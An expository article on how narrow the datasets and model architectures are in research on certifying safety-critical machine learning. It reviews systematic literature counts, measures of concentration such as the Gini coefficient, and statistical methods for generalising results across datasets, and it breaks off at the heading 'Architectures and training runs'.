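# Dataset and model diversity in the evaluation and certification of safety-critical machine learning

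## What does it mean for safety research to be narrow?

Engineers build a machine learning model by collecting examples and running a training procedure that adjusts the model until its outputs fit them, instead of writing out rules. Companies want to use such models in cars, aircraft and medical equipment, where a mistake can kill, and many researchers study how to make the models dependable and how to show that they are. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers in this field and found a lack of diversity in the datasets and models.

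An early example is *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) set out to measure how much disturbance a neural network can absorb before its answer changes. They were motivated by self-driving cars. A network that steers from camera images has to tolerate sensor noise and deliberate tampering, and anyone certifying the car would want to know how much it can tolerate. They rewrote the network as a set of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and used a solver to search for the smallest total disturbance to an input that could change the network's answer.

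They tested the technique on handwritten digits, a game in which an agent eats apples and avoids poison, and a game-like simulation of highway traffic. The digit networks in their timing tests had 100 or 200 hidden neurons. For the digits, they reported only checks on single images, and some of these checks ran past a one-hour limit. For the game and the simulator, they reported bounds covering every input that the network classifies with enough confidence. They fairly called the work "only a first tiny step" towards uses such as self-driving cars. How much of it carries over to a car depends on what one takes the experiment to be evidence for.

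### Two meanings of certification

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or severely damage property or the environment. Before such a system enters service, it usually needs certification, which is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. For cars and aircraft, many of the requirements come from standards such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C, which were written for hand-coded software.

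Machine-learning researchers also use "certification" to mean obtaining a provable guarantee about an individual decision of a neural network, as in *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of the field. The guarantee is often about robustness, which is how well a model keeps its performance when something disturbs its inputs, by chance or on purpose. Researchers focus mostly on deliberate disturbances, because a change too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer. They call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

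Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, give the usual formal definition. A network f is δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, f(x) = f(x₀).

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is a distance between two inputs, for instance the largest change to any one pixel, and δ is the largest disturbance the network should withstand. A network has certified robustness at x₀ when a mathematical proof establishes this property.

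The guarantee is solid, but it covers very little. The definition does not require f(x₀) to be the right answer, so a network that labels every image a 5 satisfies it everywhere, for any δ. The guarantee also covers only disturbances that the chosen distance captures, and Cheng and colleagues noted that bounds like theirs do not generally extend to scaling or rotating the image. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, describes the classes of attack that such proofs handle as highly restrictive. The proofs also do not scale to large networks, so in practice engineers have to rely on testing. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) adds that evidence of local robustness cannot by itself justify a claim that a whole system is safe, so a paper about "certifying" a network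 may contain nothing that an aviation authority could approve.

### Test results and conditions of use

Developers fit a model to a training set and count its errors on a test set kept out of training. They want the model to generalise, which *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) explains as performing well on previously unseen inputs. An ordinary test set measures this only for inputs of the same kind as the training data.

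Sameness in a dataset can be deliberate, as it was in MNIST, the digit collection that Cheng and colleagues used. MNIST descends from an older collection in which US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators thought this unsuitable for machine-learning experiments, so they mixed the two groups of writers. This made the experiments cleaner, but it also removed a difficulty that a digit-reading system in a bank or post office would have to handle.

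The difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it encounters in use. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones, so errors rise when the rare cases become common. Engineers limit this risk by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a driver-assistance system, the ODD might be freeways in daytime and good weather.

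Zhao and colleagues define generalisation error so that the conditions of use appear in the formula:

G = Σₓ 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)] · O(x)

The correct answer for input x is y(x), the bracketed term is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. For example, a hypothetical sign classifier might misread 1 per cent of signs in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. If a tenth of the signs it meets are in fog, its error rate is 2.9 per cent. If half of them are, the same model has an error rate of 10.5 per cent. An error rate therefore depends on both the model and the conditions, and a published accuracy figure describes the model's performance under the conditions of the test set.

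### The recurring datasets and models

A few image datasets serve as benchmarks, meaning shared tests on which different groups can compare results.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | A wider range of objects and living things | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 60,000 |
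| ImageNet | Photographs of objects, animals and much else | Generally 256 × 256, colour | More than 20,000; 1,000 in the version for its annual contest | More than 14 million |

CIFAR-10 comes from a collection of thumbnails that its makers scraped from the web, and students earned money by labelling them. Its trucks and aeroplanes are 32 pixels across. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 64 times as many pixels. (Cheng and colleagues worked with digits at 24 × 24, slightly below MNIST's standard size.)

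GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, is a set of images of German road signs in 43 classes, which makes it much closer to driving. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used it together with MNIST to test a warning device for networks in automated vehicles. Outside image recognition, researchers working on formal proofs often use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

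Convenience explains much of this. Tambon and colleagues observe that MNIST and CIFAR images are small enough for quick experiments with networks that need little computation, and that people can see at a glance what the images show. Habit also helps keep the datasets in use, since researchers need to compare new methods with old results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still lists MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB among the standard benchmarks of neural network verification.

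The same models recur as well. A model's architecture consists of its type, its layers and connections, and the activation function that each unit applies to its inputs, but not the weights learned in training. Most of the image work uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position, so it can detect an edge or a curve wherever one occurs. Pooling layers then shrink the result, for example by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, and fully connected layers finally turn it into a label.

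Transformers are the architecture behind large language models and many recent vision systems. They split the input into pieces, such as word fragments or image patches, and compute from the input itself how strongly each piece should influence each of the others.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, combine the outputs of many decision trees and are not neural networks. Each tree sorts an input by a branching series of simple questions about it. Tree ensembles can match or beat deep networks on structured data, the kind that fits in a table, so Tambon and colleagues recommend extending safety research to them.

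### What "diversity" can refer to

A complaint about lack of diversity may concern the variety within a single dataset, such as how many writers, backgrounds, kinds of weather or groups of patients it includes. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Adding more photographs of bears on grass to the same dataset would probably have helped.

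The dataset diversity of the evidence for a claim depends on how many datasets researchers have tested the claim on, and how much those datasets differ in task, source and conditions. The number alone is not enough, because the datasets may be similar. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) proposed criteria for judging how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network, and gave the certification of systems such as self-driving cars as a reason for wanting them. They tried the criteria on datasets including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All three involve labelling still images, and none is a record of driving. The images within ImageNet vary enormously, but a claim tested only on ImageNet still rests on one dataset.

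Model diversity is the number of architectures or model families behind a claim and how much they differ. The networks of Sun and colleagues ranged from a few hundred neurons to millions. Differences in design can matter as much as differences in size, sometimes for purely mathematical reasons. Tambon and colleagues describe one robustness guarantee that applies only to networks with the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, and another that requires an activation function that is differentiable everywhere. ReLU is not, so the second guarantee does not apply to ReLU networks, however many are tested.

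### Method claims and product claims

The harm done by a shortage of diversity depends on what the evidence is meant to support. Xu and colleagues make a method claim, which is a claim that a technique works in general. Motivated by the need for formal guarantees in safety-critical systems, they extend Reluplex, an existing proof tool for fully connected networks, to CNNs. They then use it to generate adversarial images and retrain the network on them to make it more robust.

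The evidence comes from one small CNN on MNIST. For a sample image of a 6, the network's classification did not change when the features entering its final layers shifted by up to 0.2, but at 0.3 the tool found a shift that changed it to a 5. After retraining on adversarial versions of the digits 1, 3 and 6, accuracy on adversarial images, all generated the same way, rose from 0 to 99.65 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 94.98 to 94.89 per cent.

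The weakness of evidence from a single dataset is easy to miss when the dataset has many images. MNIST's 10,000 test images measure a network's accuracy on MNIST quite precisely, but they amount to a single observation of whether a technique works across datasets. Another million digits would not change that, whereas a test on traffic signs with a different architecture would add evidence. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the technique works across datasets may well be true, but there is little reason to believe it.

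A product claim is a claim that one particular system is safe enough in its stated operating conditions. Ashmore and colleagues use the example of a model that classifies British road signs for a self-driving car meant for use in the UK. One architecture is enough here, since the car will carry only one. One dataset may also be enough if it covers British signs in the weather, light and state of repair that the car will encounter. Good results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would add almost no support for the claim, and even GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, contains German signs. If the stated operating conditions include wet roads at dusk and the test data leave them out, adding datasets from elsewhere will not fill the gap.

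The number of examples matters more for a product claim. Zhao and colleagues give one failure in 10,000 demands as an example of a reliability bound, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to act. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent inputs from its real conditions of use, a standard calculation supports a failure rate of no more than about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes roughly 30,000 inputs without an error, and more if the model makes even one error.

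Developers can use evidence about methods in arguments about products, usually through a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe for a given application in a defined operating environment. In the version that Zhao and colleagues propose, evidence from development, including proofs of robustness, provides some initial confidence that the error rate is below a bound. Data from operation then strengthen or weaken that confidence. A training technique that has worked well on many datasets and architectures gives the developers of a road-sign classifier some reason for optimism before the car is driven. If the technique has been tested only on images of digits, nearly all the confidence has to come from operational data, which for a car are the slowest and most dangerous data to collect.

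## How concentrated are the datasets and models in published safety studies?

Xu and colleagues tested their technique on one small network and one dataset of digits. Tambon and colleagues went through the research on certifying machine learning and counted how typical such narrow testing is, in the review that found a lack of diversity.

### The 2021 count

Their study is a systematic literature review, which means they followed a fixed procedure for finding and selecting papers instead of choosing ones they knew. They searched seven academic databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020. The search terms covered machine learning, safety and certification, plus transport words such as "automotive", "aerospace" and "pilot", because "certification" alone returned too much irrelevant material. Google Scholar, which searches the full text of documents, supplied 11,912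 of the 13,464 results. One irrelevant result was a thesis that matched because its author had certified it as their own work.

| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Results from all seven databases | 13,464 |
| After a stricter search within the Google Scholar results and removal of duplicates | 2,914 |
| After two of the authors checked the titles and abstracts from Google Scholar | 1,463 |
| After two of the authors applied the selection rules to everything left | 249 |
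| After a full reading, with checks on scope and quality | 213 |
| After adding four papers that the others cited repeatedly | 217 |

The selection rules admitted papers on making a model comply with a safety standard and papers on general techniques that might help, such as training for robustness. They excluded surveys, workshop papers, papers that only improve accuracy, and techniques that could not apply to transport. Two authors applied these rules independently and disagreed about 300 of the 1,463 papers, roughly one in five. After discussion, they accepted 86 of the 300. A different team would probably have chosen a somewhat different set.

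Nearly three-quarters of the selected papers used neural networks. Just over 12 per cent studied reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Many reinforcement-learning systems also contain neural networks, so the real share of neural networks may be higher. CNNs were especially common, but the review doesn't count individual architectures, so its evidence on model diversity is less detailed than its evidence on datasets.

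MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet were the most used datasets, and only about a fifth of the datasets were directly related to driving or aviation. The driving datasets included sets of traffic signs and Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street scenes, but none was widely used. In aviation, ACAS Xu was a common test case, although it is only loosely a dataset.

A fifth seems very low for a collection of papers that the reviewers found partly by searching for transport words, but the scoring system explains some of it. Reviewers gave each paper on a general technique up to two points for its value to certification and up to two for an experiment on a transport system, then averaged the two scores. A paper needed an average of one to pass this criterion, so it could pass with full marks for its value to certification and no transport experiment.

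So the figure is weak evidence of how carmakers test their products. Companies contributed to about 40 per cent of the papers, but the count omits any tests they ran on their own recordings and never published. Tambon and colleagues measured the evidence behind published techniques, which mostly supports claims about methods. Only 14 of the 217 papers proposed a way of certifying a whole system, and the reviewers found hardly any practical case studies among them.

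The review's chart of datasets shows only those that appeared in more than three papers, so it makes the literature look more concentrated than it was. If the estimate of a fifth comes from this chart, it may also be too low. Driving research had no standard dataset at the time, so its papers were spread over many datasets, some of which could easily have fallen below the cut-off.

The review also excluded techniques that apply only to medicine, so its figures can't be carried over to medical systems, which may well use more tabular data and fewer photographs. Reinforcement learning is also hard to include in a dataset count, because the model generates its own data by acting in an environment, often a simulated one. Tambon and colleagues found a similar narrowness there, as researchers who offered guarantees for learned controllers usually demonstrated them on toy problems or simple control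 tasks.

### Measuring concentration

Knowing that three datasets were the most popular doesn't allow a comparison between fields or between years. For that, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the Gini coefficient, which social scientists use to measure inequality. If a field uses n datasets, and xᵢ is the number of times its papers use dataset i, the coefficient is

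G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n · Σⱼ xⱼ)

The Gini coefficient is the average difference in number of uses between two datasets, divided by twice the average number of uses per dataset. It is 0 when papers use every dataset equally often, and it approaches 1 when one of many datasets accounts for nearly all the uses.

Suppose the papers in a field have used five datasets 40, 20, 10, 5 and 5 times. The differences between the ten possible pairs of counts add up to 170. The formula includes each pair twice, so the numerator is 340. With 80 uses in total, the denominator is 2 × 5 × 80 = 800, and G is 340/800 = 0.425.

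With only five datasets, the formula cannot give more than 0.8, which it reaches when one dataset accounts for all 80 uses. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by n/(n − 1), which is 5/4 here. This raises the maximum to 1 and the example's score to 0.53.

The coefficient measures how unequally datasets are used and doesn't account for how many there are. A high value shows that a few datasets dominate, but a low value doesn't prove that a field's datasets are diverse. Suppose a field has only two datasets, each with 40 uses. Its coefficient is 0, the lowest possible, although all its evidence comes from two sources. If ten researchers then each use a different new dataset once, the corrected coefficient rises to 0.79, even though the evidence is more varied than before.

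### Machine learning as a whole

Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine-learning papers, datasets and results that anyone could add to. They downloaded it in June 2021 and grouped the papers by task, such as facial recognition or judging the sentiment of a text. They kept the 133 larger tasks, which left 26,691 papers and 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets. They then calculated a corrected Gini coefficient for each task in each year that the task had at least ten papers.

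Young or small tasks can have unusual Gini coefficients, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that accounts for each task's size and age. According to the model, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, which means its use of datasets was almost as unequal as income in South Africa. The World Bank income figures the researchers cite range from about 0.25 in Slovenia to 0.63 in South Africa.

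Concentration rose in vision tasks, in line with the general trend. The rise was weaker in language tasks, and whether it appeared at all depended on the exact form of the statistical model. No other result depended on that choice, so the evidence for growing concentration is much stronger for images than for text.

Koch and colleagues describe the trend as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", but a rising Gini coefficient alone doesn't establish that. It can also rise because researchers publish new datasets that hardly anyone else adopts, as in the example with ten newcomers. The study's other results suggest that this at least partly explains the rise, since the research communities were creating plenty of datasets but using them less than the established ones.

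They also measured how often researchers use a dataset built for a different task. The table gives the median across task communities. "Methods" covers general techniques, such as transferring what a model has learned on one problem to another.

| Group of tasks | Share of uses that involve a borrowed dataset | Share of datasets that the community made for its own task |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
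| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The first column measures how often papers use borrowed datasets, and the second counts each dataset once, however many papers use it. Together they show that the typical vision community made about half of its datasets itself but ran most of its experiments on borrowed ones. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49 per cent of papers evaluated on a dataset designed for that purpose.

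Borrowing a dataset made for another task can be harmless. Researchers may adapt old images properly by adding new labels, and Koch and colleagues stress that sharing datasets has helped the field advance. They had too little data to say whether borrowing was becoming more common. Testing a safety technique for cars on MNIST, however, means using images of handwritten digits, which are very different from road scenes. Researchers borrow heavily in computer vision, where most research on safety-critical systems also takes place.

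Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that account for more than half of all uses in the catalogue. Two datasets from the same laboratory may well share methods for collecting and labelling images, so they can add less diversity than two from different laboratories.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same catalogue to study 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. They found that the most popular 5 per cent of vision datasets accounted for as many papers as the other 95 per cent. In language, the top 10 per cent accounted for as many as the other 90 per cent. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time.

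Old datasets have had longer to collect papers, which could produce much of this inequality without any recent preference for them. To reduce the effect of age, Ott and colleagues looked separately at datasets whose first results dated from 2018. Among these, the top 21 per cent in vision and the top 22 per cent in language had as many papers as the rest combined. Popularity was still very uneven, but less so, and vision and language were nearly the same. Age therefore seems to account for a good part of the overall pattern, especially in vision, where a few popular old datasets have been accumulating papers for years.

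The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because both depend on Papers With Code. The catalogue's coverage is incomplete and favours recent work. It also recorded many uses automatically when a dataset's name appeared several times in a paper, though Koch and colleagues filtered out some of the resulting errors. Neither study has separate results for safety research. They do show that the concentration Tambon and colleagues found is not unique to safety researchers, who mostly use the same datasets as the rest of machine learning.

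### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The 2021 count covers papers only up to September 2020, before transformers became common in image recognition, so a repeat would be useful. A search of general safety and driving reviews from 2025 and 2026 found none, but it did not cover aviation or safe reinforcement learning. The best available evidence on whether concentration has changed comes from reviews of related subjects, none of which is a direct substitute.

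The most detailed review covers model stealing, in which an attacker sends inputs to someone else's model and trains a copy on its outputs. Tambon and colleagues left this security problem out of their review, but it is studied on image classifiers much like those in robustness studies. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on stealing such classifiers and recorded the datasets used to train the target models.

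| Dataset | Content | Papers out of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 38 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, in MNIST's format | 18 |
| SVHN | House numbers photographed from the street | 15 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | A wider range of objects and living things | 8 |

CIFAR-10 appears in four papers out of five. Fashion-MNIST's creators introduced it because researchers had come to regard MNIST as overused and too easy, but it hasn't displaced MNIST in this literature, and both are among the three most common datasets. The 13 papers that use traffic-sign data suggest some interest in driving.

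The range of architectures was also narrow. ResNet34, a CNN with 34 layers, was the target in 20 papers, and the other frequent choices (AlexNet, LeNet, ResNet18 and several versions of VGG) are also CNNs. Another 13 papers used CNNs of the researchers' own design, and six did not fully describe the target.

One team trained 16 architectures on each of four datasets. The resulting 64 combinations of model and dataset are more than a quarter of all those that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated, so the total makes the typical paper look far more varied than it is.

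Dataset use is less concentrated in papers on image augmentation, which means altering existing images to produce extra ones for training or testing. The most used datasets are still familiar ones, but none dominates as CIFAR-10 does in model stealing. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that, across 56 papers, ImageNet's share was 18.56 per cent, CIFAR-100's was 11.34 per cent and CIFAR-10's was 10.31 per cent. These percentages match 18, 11 and 10 uses out of 97, so they are probably shares of all dataset uses. If so, ImageNet appeared in about a third of the papers and CIFAR-10 in fewer than a fifth.

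For driving, by contrast, Tambon and colleagues found no dataset in general use among certification papers from 2015 to 2020, even though specialists in driving perception already had one. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) describes how KITTI, recorded in and around the German city of Karlsruhe and released in 2012, became the central point of reference for those specialists, but certification researchers apparently did not settle on it.

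Since then a successor has come to dominate at least one area. nuScenes, published in 2020, combines recordings from several cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys research that uses large pre-trained models to generate and analyse driving scenarios, and it counts a dataset only when a paper used it, not when a paper only cited it. nuScenes had 52 uses, followed by the Waymo Open dataset with 19, DRAMA with 4 and HighD with 3.

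Researchers have many driving datasets to choose from. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) cites a 2024 survey that listed 265, and it too regards nuScenes as one of the most influential of recent years. For a claim about cars, a result on nuScenes is far stronger evidence than a result on MNIST, because the images show actual traffic. But the large driving datasets of this generation still cover only a small number of cities or regions, and a technique that has been shown to work only on nuScenes has passed just one relevant test.

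Studies also cover sensors unevenly. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of how researchers test automated vehicles, lists 40 studies of camera perception, 17 of lidar and 7 of radar. Another 37 tested complete driving systems. These counts don't show how varied the data and networks were, but they suggest that conclusions about perception in cars rest mainly on camera studies, although many vehicles also carry other sensors.

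### The opposite problem in tabular data

Research on tabular data, by contrast, is spread across many datasets. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models, such as slightly changing the amount of a fraudulent payment so that a fraud detector lets it through. The studies used 61 different datasets. Only one study used each of 32 datasets (a summary in the same review gives 34), and just five datasets appeared in more than four studies.

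Almost two-thirds of the 53 studies tested their attack on no more than two datasets, although together the studies used 61. Twelve used one dataset, 22 used two, and the remaining 19 used between three and six. Dataset diversity should be judged separately for each claim. When a technique has been tested on only one or two datasets, the other 59 or 60 provide no evidence about it.

Fragmentation makes it hard to combine results. If one attack fools a phishing filter in 90 per cent of cases and another fools a network intrusion detector in 60 per cent, the first attack may be better, or the phishing filter may have been easier to fool. Only testing both attacks on the same data could settle this, and such tests are rare when more than half of the datasets each appear in only one study.

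Using the same dataset isn't enough to make results comparable. Most of the model-stealing papers use CIFAR-10, yet Oliynyk and colleagues concluded that only a small fraction of the attacks can be compared fairly, because the papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. When they sorted the papers by these assumptions, the largest comparable group contained at most 11 of the 47.

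Some of the tabular datasets are also odd choices for the purpose. One contains measurements of iris flowers from 1936, and another covers wine quality. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that neither has a well-defined adversary. Such data can be used in controlled experiments, but they reveal little about whether an attack would matter in practice. The reviewers judged other datasets much more suitable, including those on fraud, phishing and malicious software, where the attacker has an obvious motive.

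They also defend some of the single-dataset studies. A team that wants to know whether an attack on a particular kind of fraud detector is feasible may need only data about that kind of fraud, and it may have had to collect the data itself at considerable cost. This is close to the reasoning behind a product claim. Using a single dataset becomes a problem when the same team presents its attack as a general method.

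Research on tabular data can concentrate on a few datasets instead of being fragmented across many. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) reports that two tabular datasets are the most common in research on software fairness, where researchers study whether a model treats different groups equally. One contains census records on adults' incomes and the other German credit applications. Fairness researchers can therefore compare methods on the same data, but a method can do well on both datasets because of something peculiar to them, which is the same risk that researchers run when they rely on CIFAR-10.

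## What can a test on one dataset show about another?

The danger of relying on one or two datasets depends on how much results usually vary from one dataset to another.

Suppose a team trains the same type of network on several image datasets in turn and measures its error rate on each dataset's test images. A standard way to write the error measured on dataset j is

yⱼ = μ + dⱼ + eⱼ

Here μ is the average error over all the datasets the team might have chosen. The dataset effect, dⱼ, is how much harder or easier dataset j is than average, and its variance across datasets is t². The last term, eⱼ, comes from the luck of which images ended up in the test set. With n test images its variance is s²/n, where s² is the variance of the result on a single image. If the team estimates μ by averaging over k datasets of n images each, the variance of the estimate is

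t²/k + s²/(kn)

Extra images reduce only the part that contains s, whereas extra datasets reduce both parts.

For example, suppose the average error is 5 per cent and t is 3 percentage points. The network gets each image either right or wrong, so s² is 0.05 × 0.95, and s is about 21.8 percentage points. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, and it is roughly how far the estimate typically lies from the true average.

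| Test data | Error due to choice of datasets (points) | Error due to choice of images (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset of 10,000 images | 3.00 | 0.22 | 3.01 |
| One dataset of 1,000,000 images | 3.00 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| Nine datasets of 10,000 images | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A hundred times as many images improve the estimate by a hundredth of a point. Eight more datasets cut the standard error by two-thirds.

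The figure of 3 points is an assumption, and a team with only one dataset cannot check it because a single result has no spread. If the team computes an error bar from the number of images alone, it will report 0.22 points, about a fourteenth of the true figure. Even nine datasets give only a rough estimate of t. If their results have a standard deviation of 3 points and the dataset effects follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for t is about 2.0 to 5.7 points.

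For some techniques, t may well be close to zero, in which case one dataset would have been enough. But the team can only find this out by testing on other datasets.

### Similar datasets

The calculation for nine datasets assumes that their effects are independent, which is doubtful when the datasets share an image format or come from the same laboratory. If the correlation between the effects of any two datasets is r, then k datasets are worth only

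k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.5, nine datasets are worth 9/5 = 1.8, and the standard error is 2.24 points instead of 1.00. Adding more datasets of the same sort hardly helps, since the formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

Similar datasets also make the evidence look more precise than it is, because their results tend to agree. In this example, the nine results would typically have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points instead of 3. A team that assumed the datasets were independent would report a standard error of about 0.7 points, less than a third of the correct value.

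This can happen inside a benchmark suite, a collection of tasks whose results researchers combine into one score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of VTAB, a suite of 19 vision tasks. Two of the tasks, one about counting objects and one about distance, use the same computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, so a plain average over the 19 tasks counts those pictures twice.

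### Comparing methods over several datasets

Papers on training techniques usually compare a new method with an old one, so the relevant quantity is the difference in their performance on each dataset. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) is the standard reference for such comparisons. In its tests, the sample size is the number of datasets, regardless of how many images each contains, and the variance comes from differences between datasets.

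Demšar objects to averaging error rates over unrelated problems, since error rates on digits and tumours may not be comparable. For the same reason, μ in the model above means little unless the datasets have something in common. Averages make more sense for related problems, such as databases on the same disease from different institutions.

The sign test counts the datasets on which each method wins instead of averaging scores. If two methods are equally good, each has an even chance of winning on any dataset, and one or the other will win on all three of three datasets a quarter of the time. Winning on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that a method is better in general. With nine datasets, a method needs eight wins for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

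Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which also accounts for the size of each difference. The researcher ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. In Demšar's example, a decision-tree program with one tuned setting did better than the untuned version on ten of 14 datasets, worse on two and equally well on two. The rank sums were 93 and 12. For 14 datasets the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the tuning helped.

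García and Herrera (2008) proposed more powerful procedures for comparing every method with every other. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, including Demšar, made a more basic criticism in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016). They point out that with enough datasets, even a trivial difference will be significant under the signed-ranks test. They also criticise an earlier Bayesian method because its conclusions apply only to the datasets tested.

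Their own model has the same structure as the one above. Each dataset has its own true difference between the two methods, drawn from a common distribution that the model estimates from all the results together. The model also allows the noise to differ between datasets. *Time for a change* (2016) notes that the noise can vary a good deal because datasets differ in size and complexity. The model predicts whether, on the next unseen dataset, the new method will most probably be better by more than one percentage point, worse by more than one point, or practically the same. This is much closer to what an engineer considering the method needs to know.

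### How many datasets are enough?

Matteucci, Arzamasov and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Experimental Studies*, turn this into a question about the size of a study. A researcher first decides whether "dataset" is a factor to generalise over or one to hold constant, as in a study of performance on one particular dataset. This is close to the distinction between a method claim and a product claim. If the study is meant to generalise, its generalisability is

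Pr( d(X, Y) ≤ ε )

where X and Y are the results of two versions of the study, each run on n randomly drawn datasets, d is a measure of how much the results differ, and ε is the largest difference that the researcher will tolerate.

Matteucci and colleagues applied this to a benchmark of encoders, which turn categories such as job titles into numbers. The original study had used 30 datasets. They asked how many it would need for the same encoders to rank highest with 95 per cent probability, under a strict tolerance. One combination of model, tuning and accuracy measure needed 28 datasets, so 30 was enough, but another needed 47. With much looser requirements, fewer than ten were enough.

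Those numbers apply to a comparison of many encoders, some of which presumably perform similarly. Fewer datasets would be enough to detect a large difference between two methods. Still, most of the tabular attack studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed used only one or two datasets.

The required number is itself an estimate. In simulations, Matteucci and colleagues' estimates were usually within a factor of two of the correct number once they had 20 preliminary experiments, and they warn that an estimate from a single experiment is unreliable. In a follow-up, *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) proved that for large studies the disagreement between two replications shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as t/√k. They suggest running experiments in batches and stopping when the estimated requirement falls below the number already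 done. In a simulation on the encoder data with batches of ten, this procedure stopped at 20 datasets, with an estimated requirement of 13.

### Are published datasets a random sample?

All these calculations treat the tested datasets as random draws from some population. Matteucci and Neumann state that their estimates extend to new datasets only if the pool of datasets represents the population of interest. It is hard even to say what that population is for published benchmarks, and nobody draws them from it at random.

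Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers ask for results on well-known benchmarks, so researchers choose those benchmarks whether or not they suit the question. This can favour one kind of model. GLUE, for years the usual test of language models, has eight tasks, seven of which involve relating two or more pieces of text. Transformers have a built-in mechanism for doing so. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop other architectures.

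To see how much the choice of tasks matters, one study took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and ranked the models again on every possible subset of tasks. Six different models came first at least once across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks. In the Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks the study lists separately.

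They also ranked 32 vision models on VTAB, whose 19 tasks include analysing medical images and judging the distance to the nearest vehicle in images from a car's camera. The average rank correlation between a single task and the overall score was about 0.60. Ignoring ties, a task and the overall score therefore put about four in five pairs of models in the same order on average. Some tasks had a negative correlation with the overall score. Since each task contributes to that score, its agreement with the other 18 tasks must be somewhat weaker.

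It is also unclear in which direction a selection of published datasets is biased. The small, clean images in popular datasets may be easier than the images a car's camera records, but some researchers build test sets specifically to make models fail. Bias in either direction does not shrink as k grows, so the standard error of 1.00 for nine datasets does not include it.

Random sampling is possible when someone can list the population. For instance, a developer could list the hospitals that own a certain scanner and draw ten at random. The formulas would then apply to all the listed hospitals, but not to hospitals with other scanners.

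### Architectures and training runs

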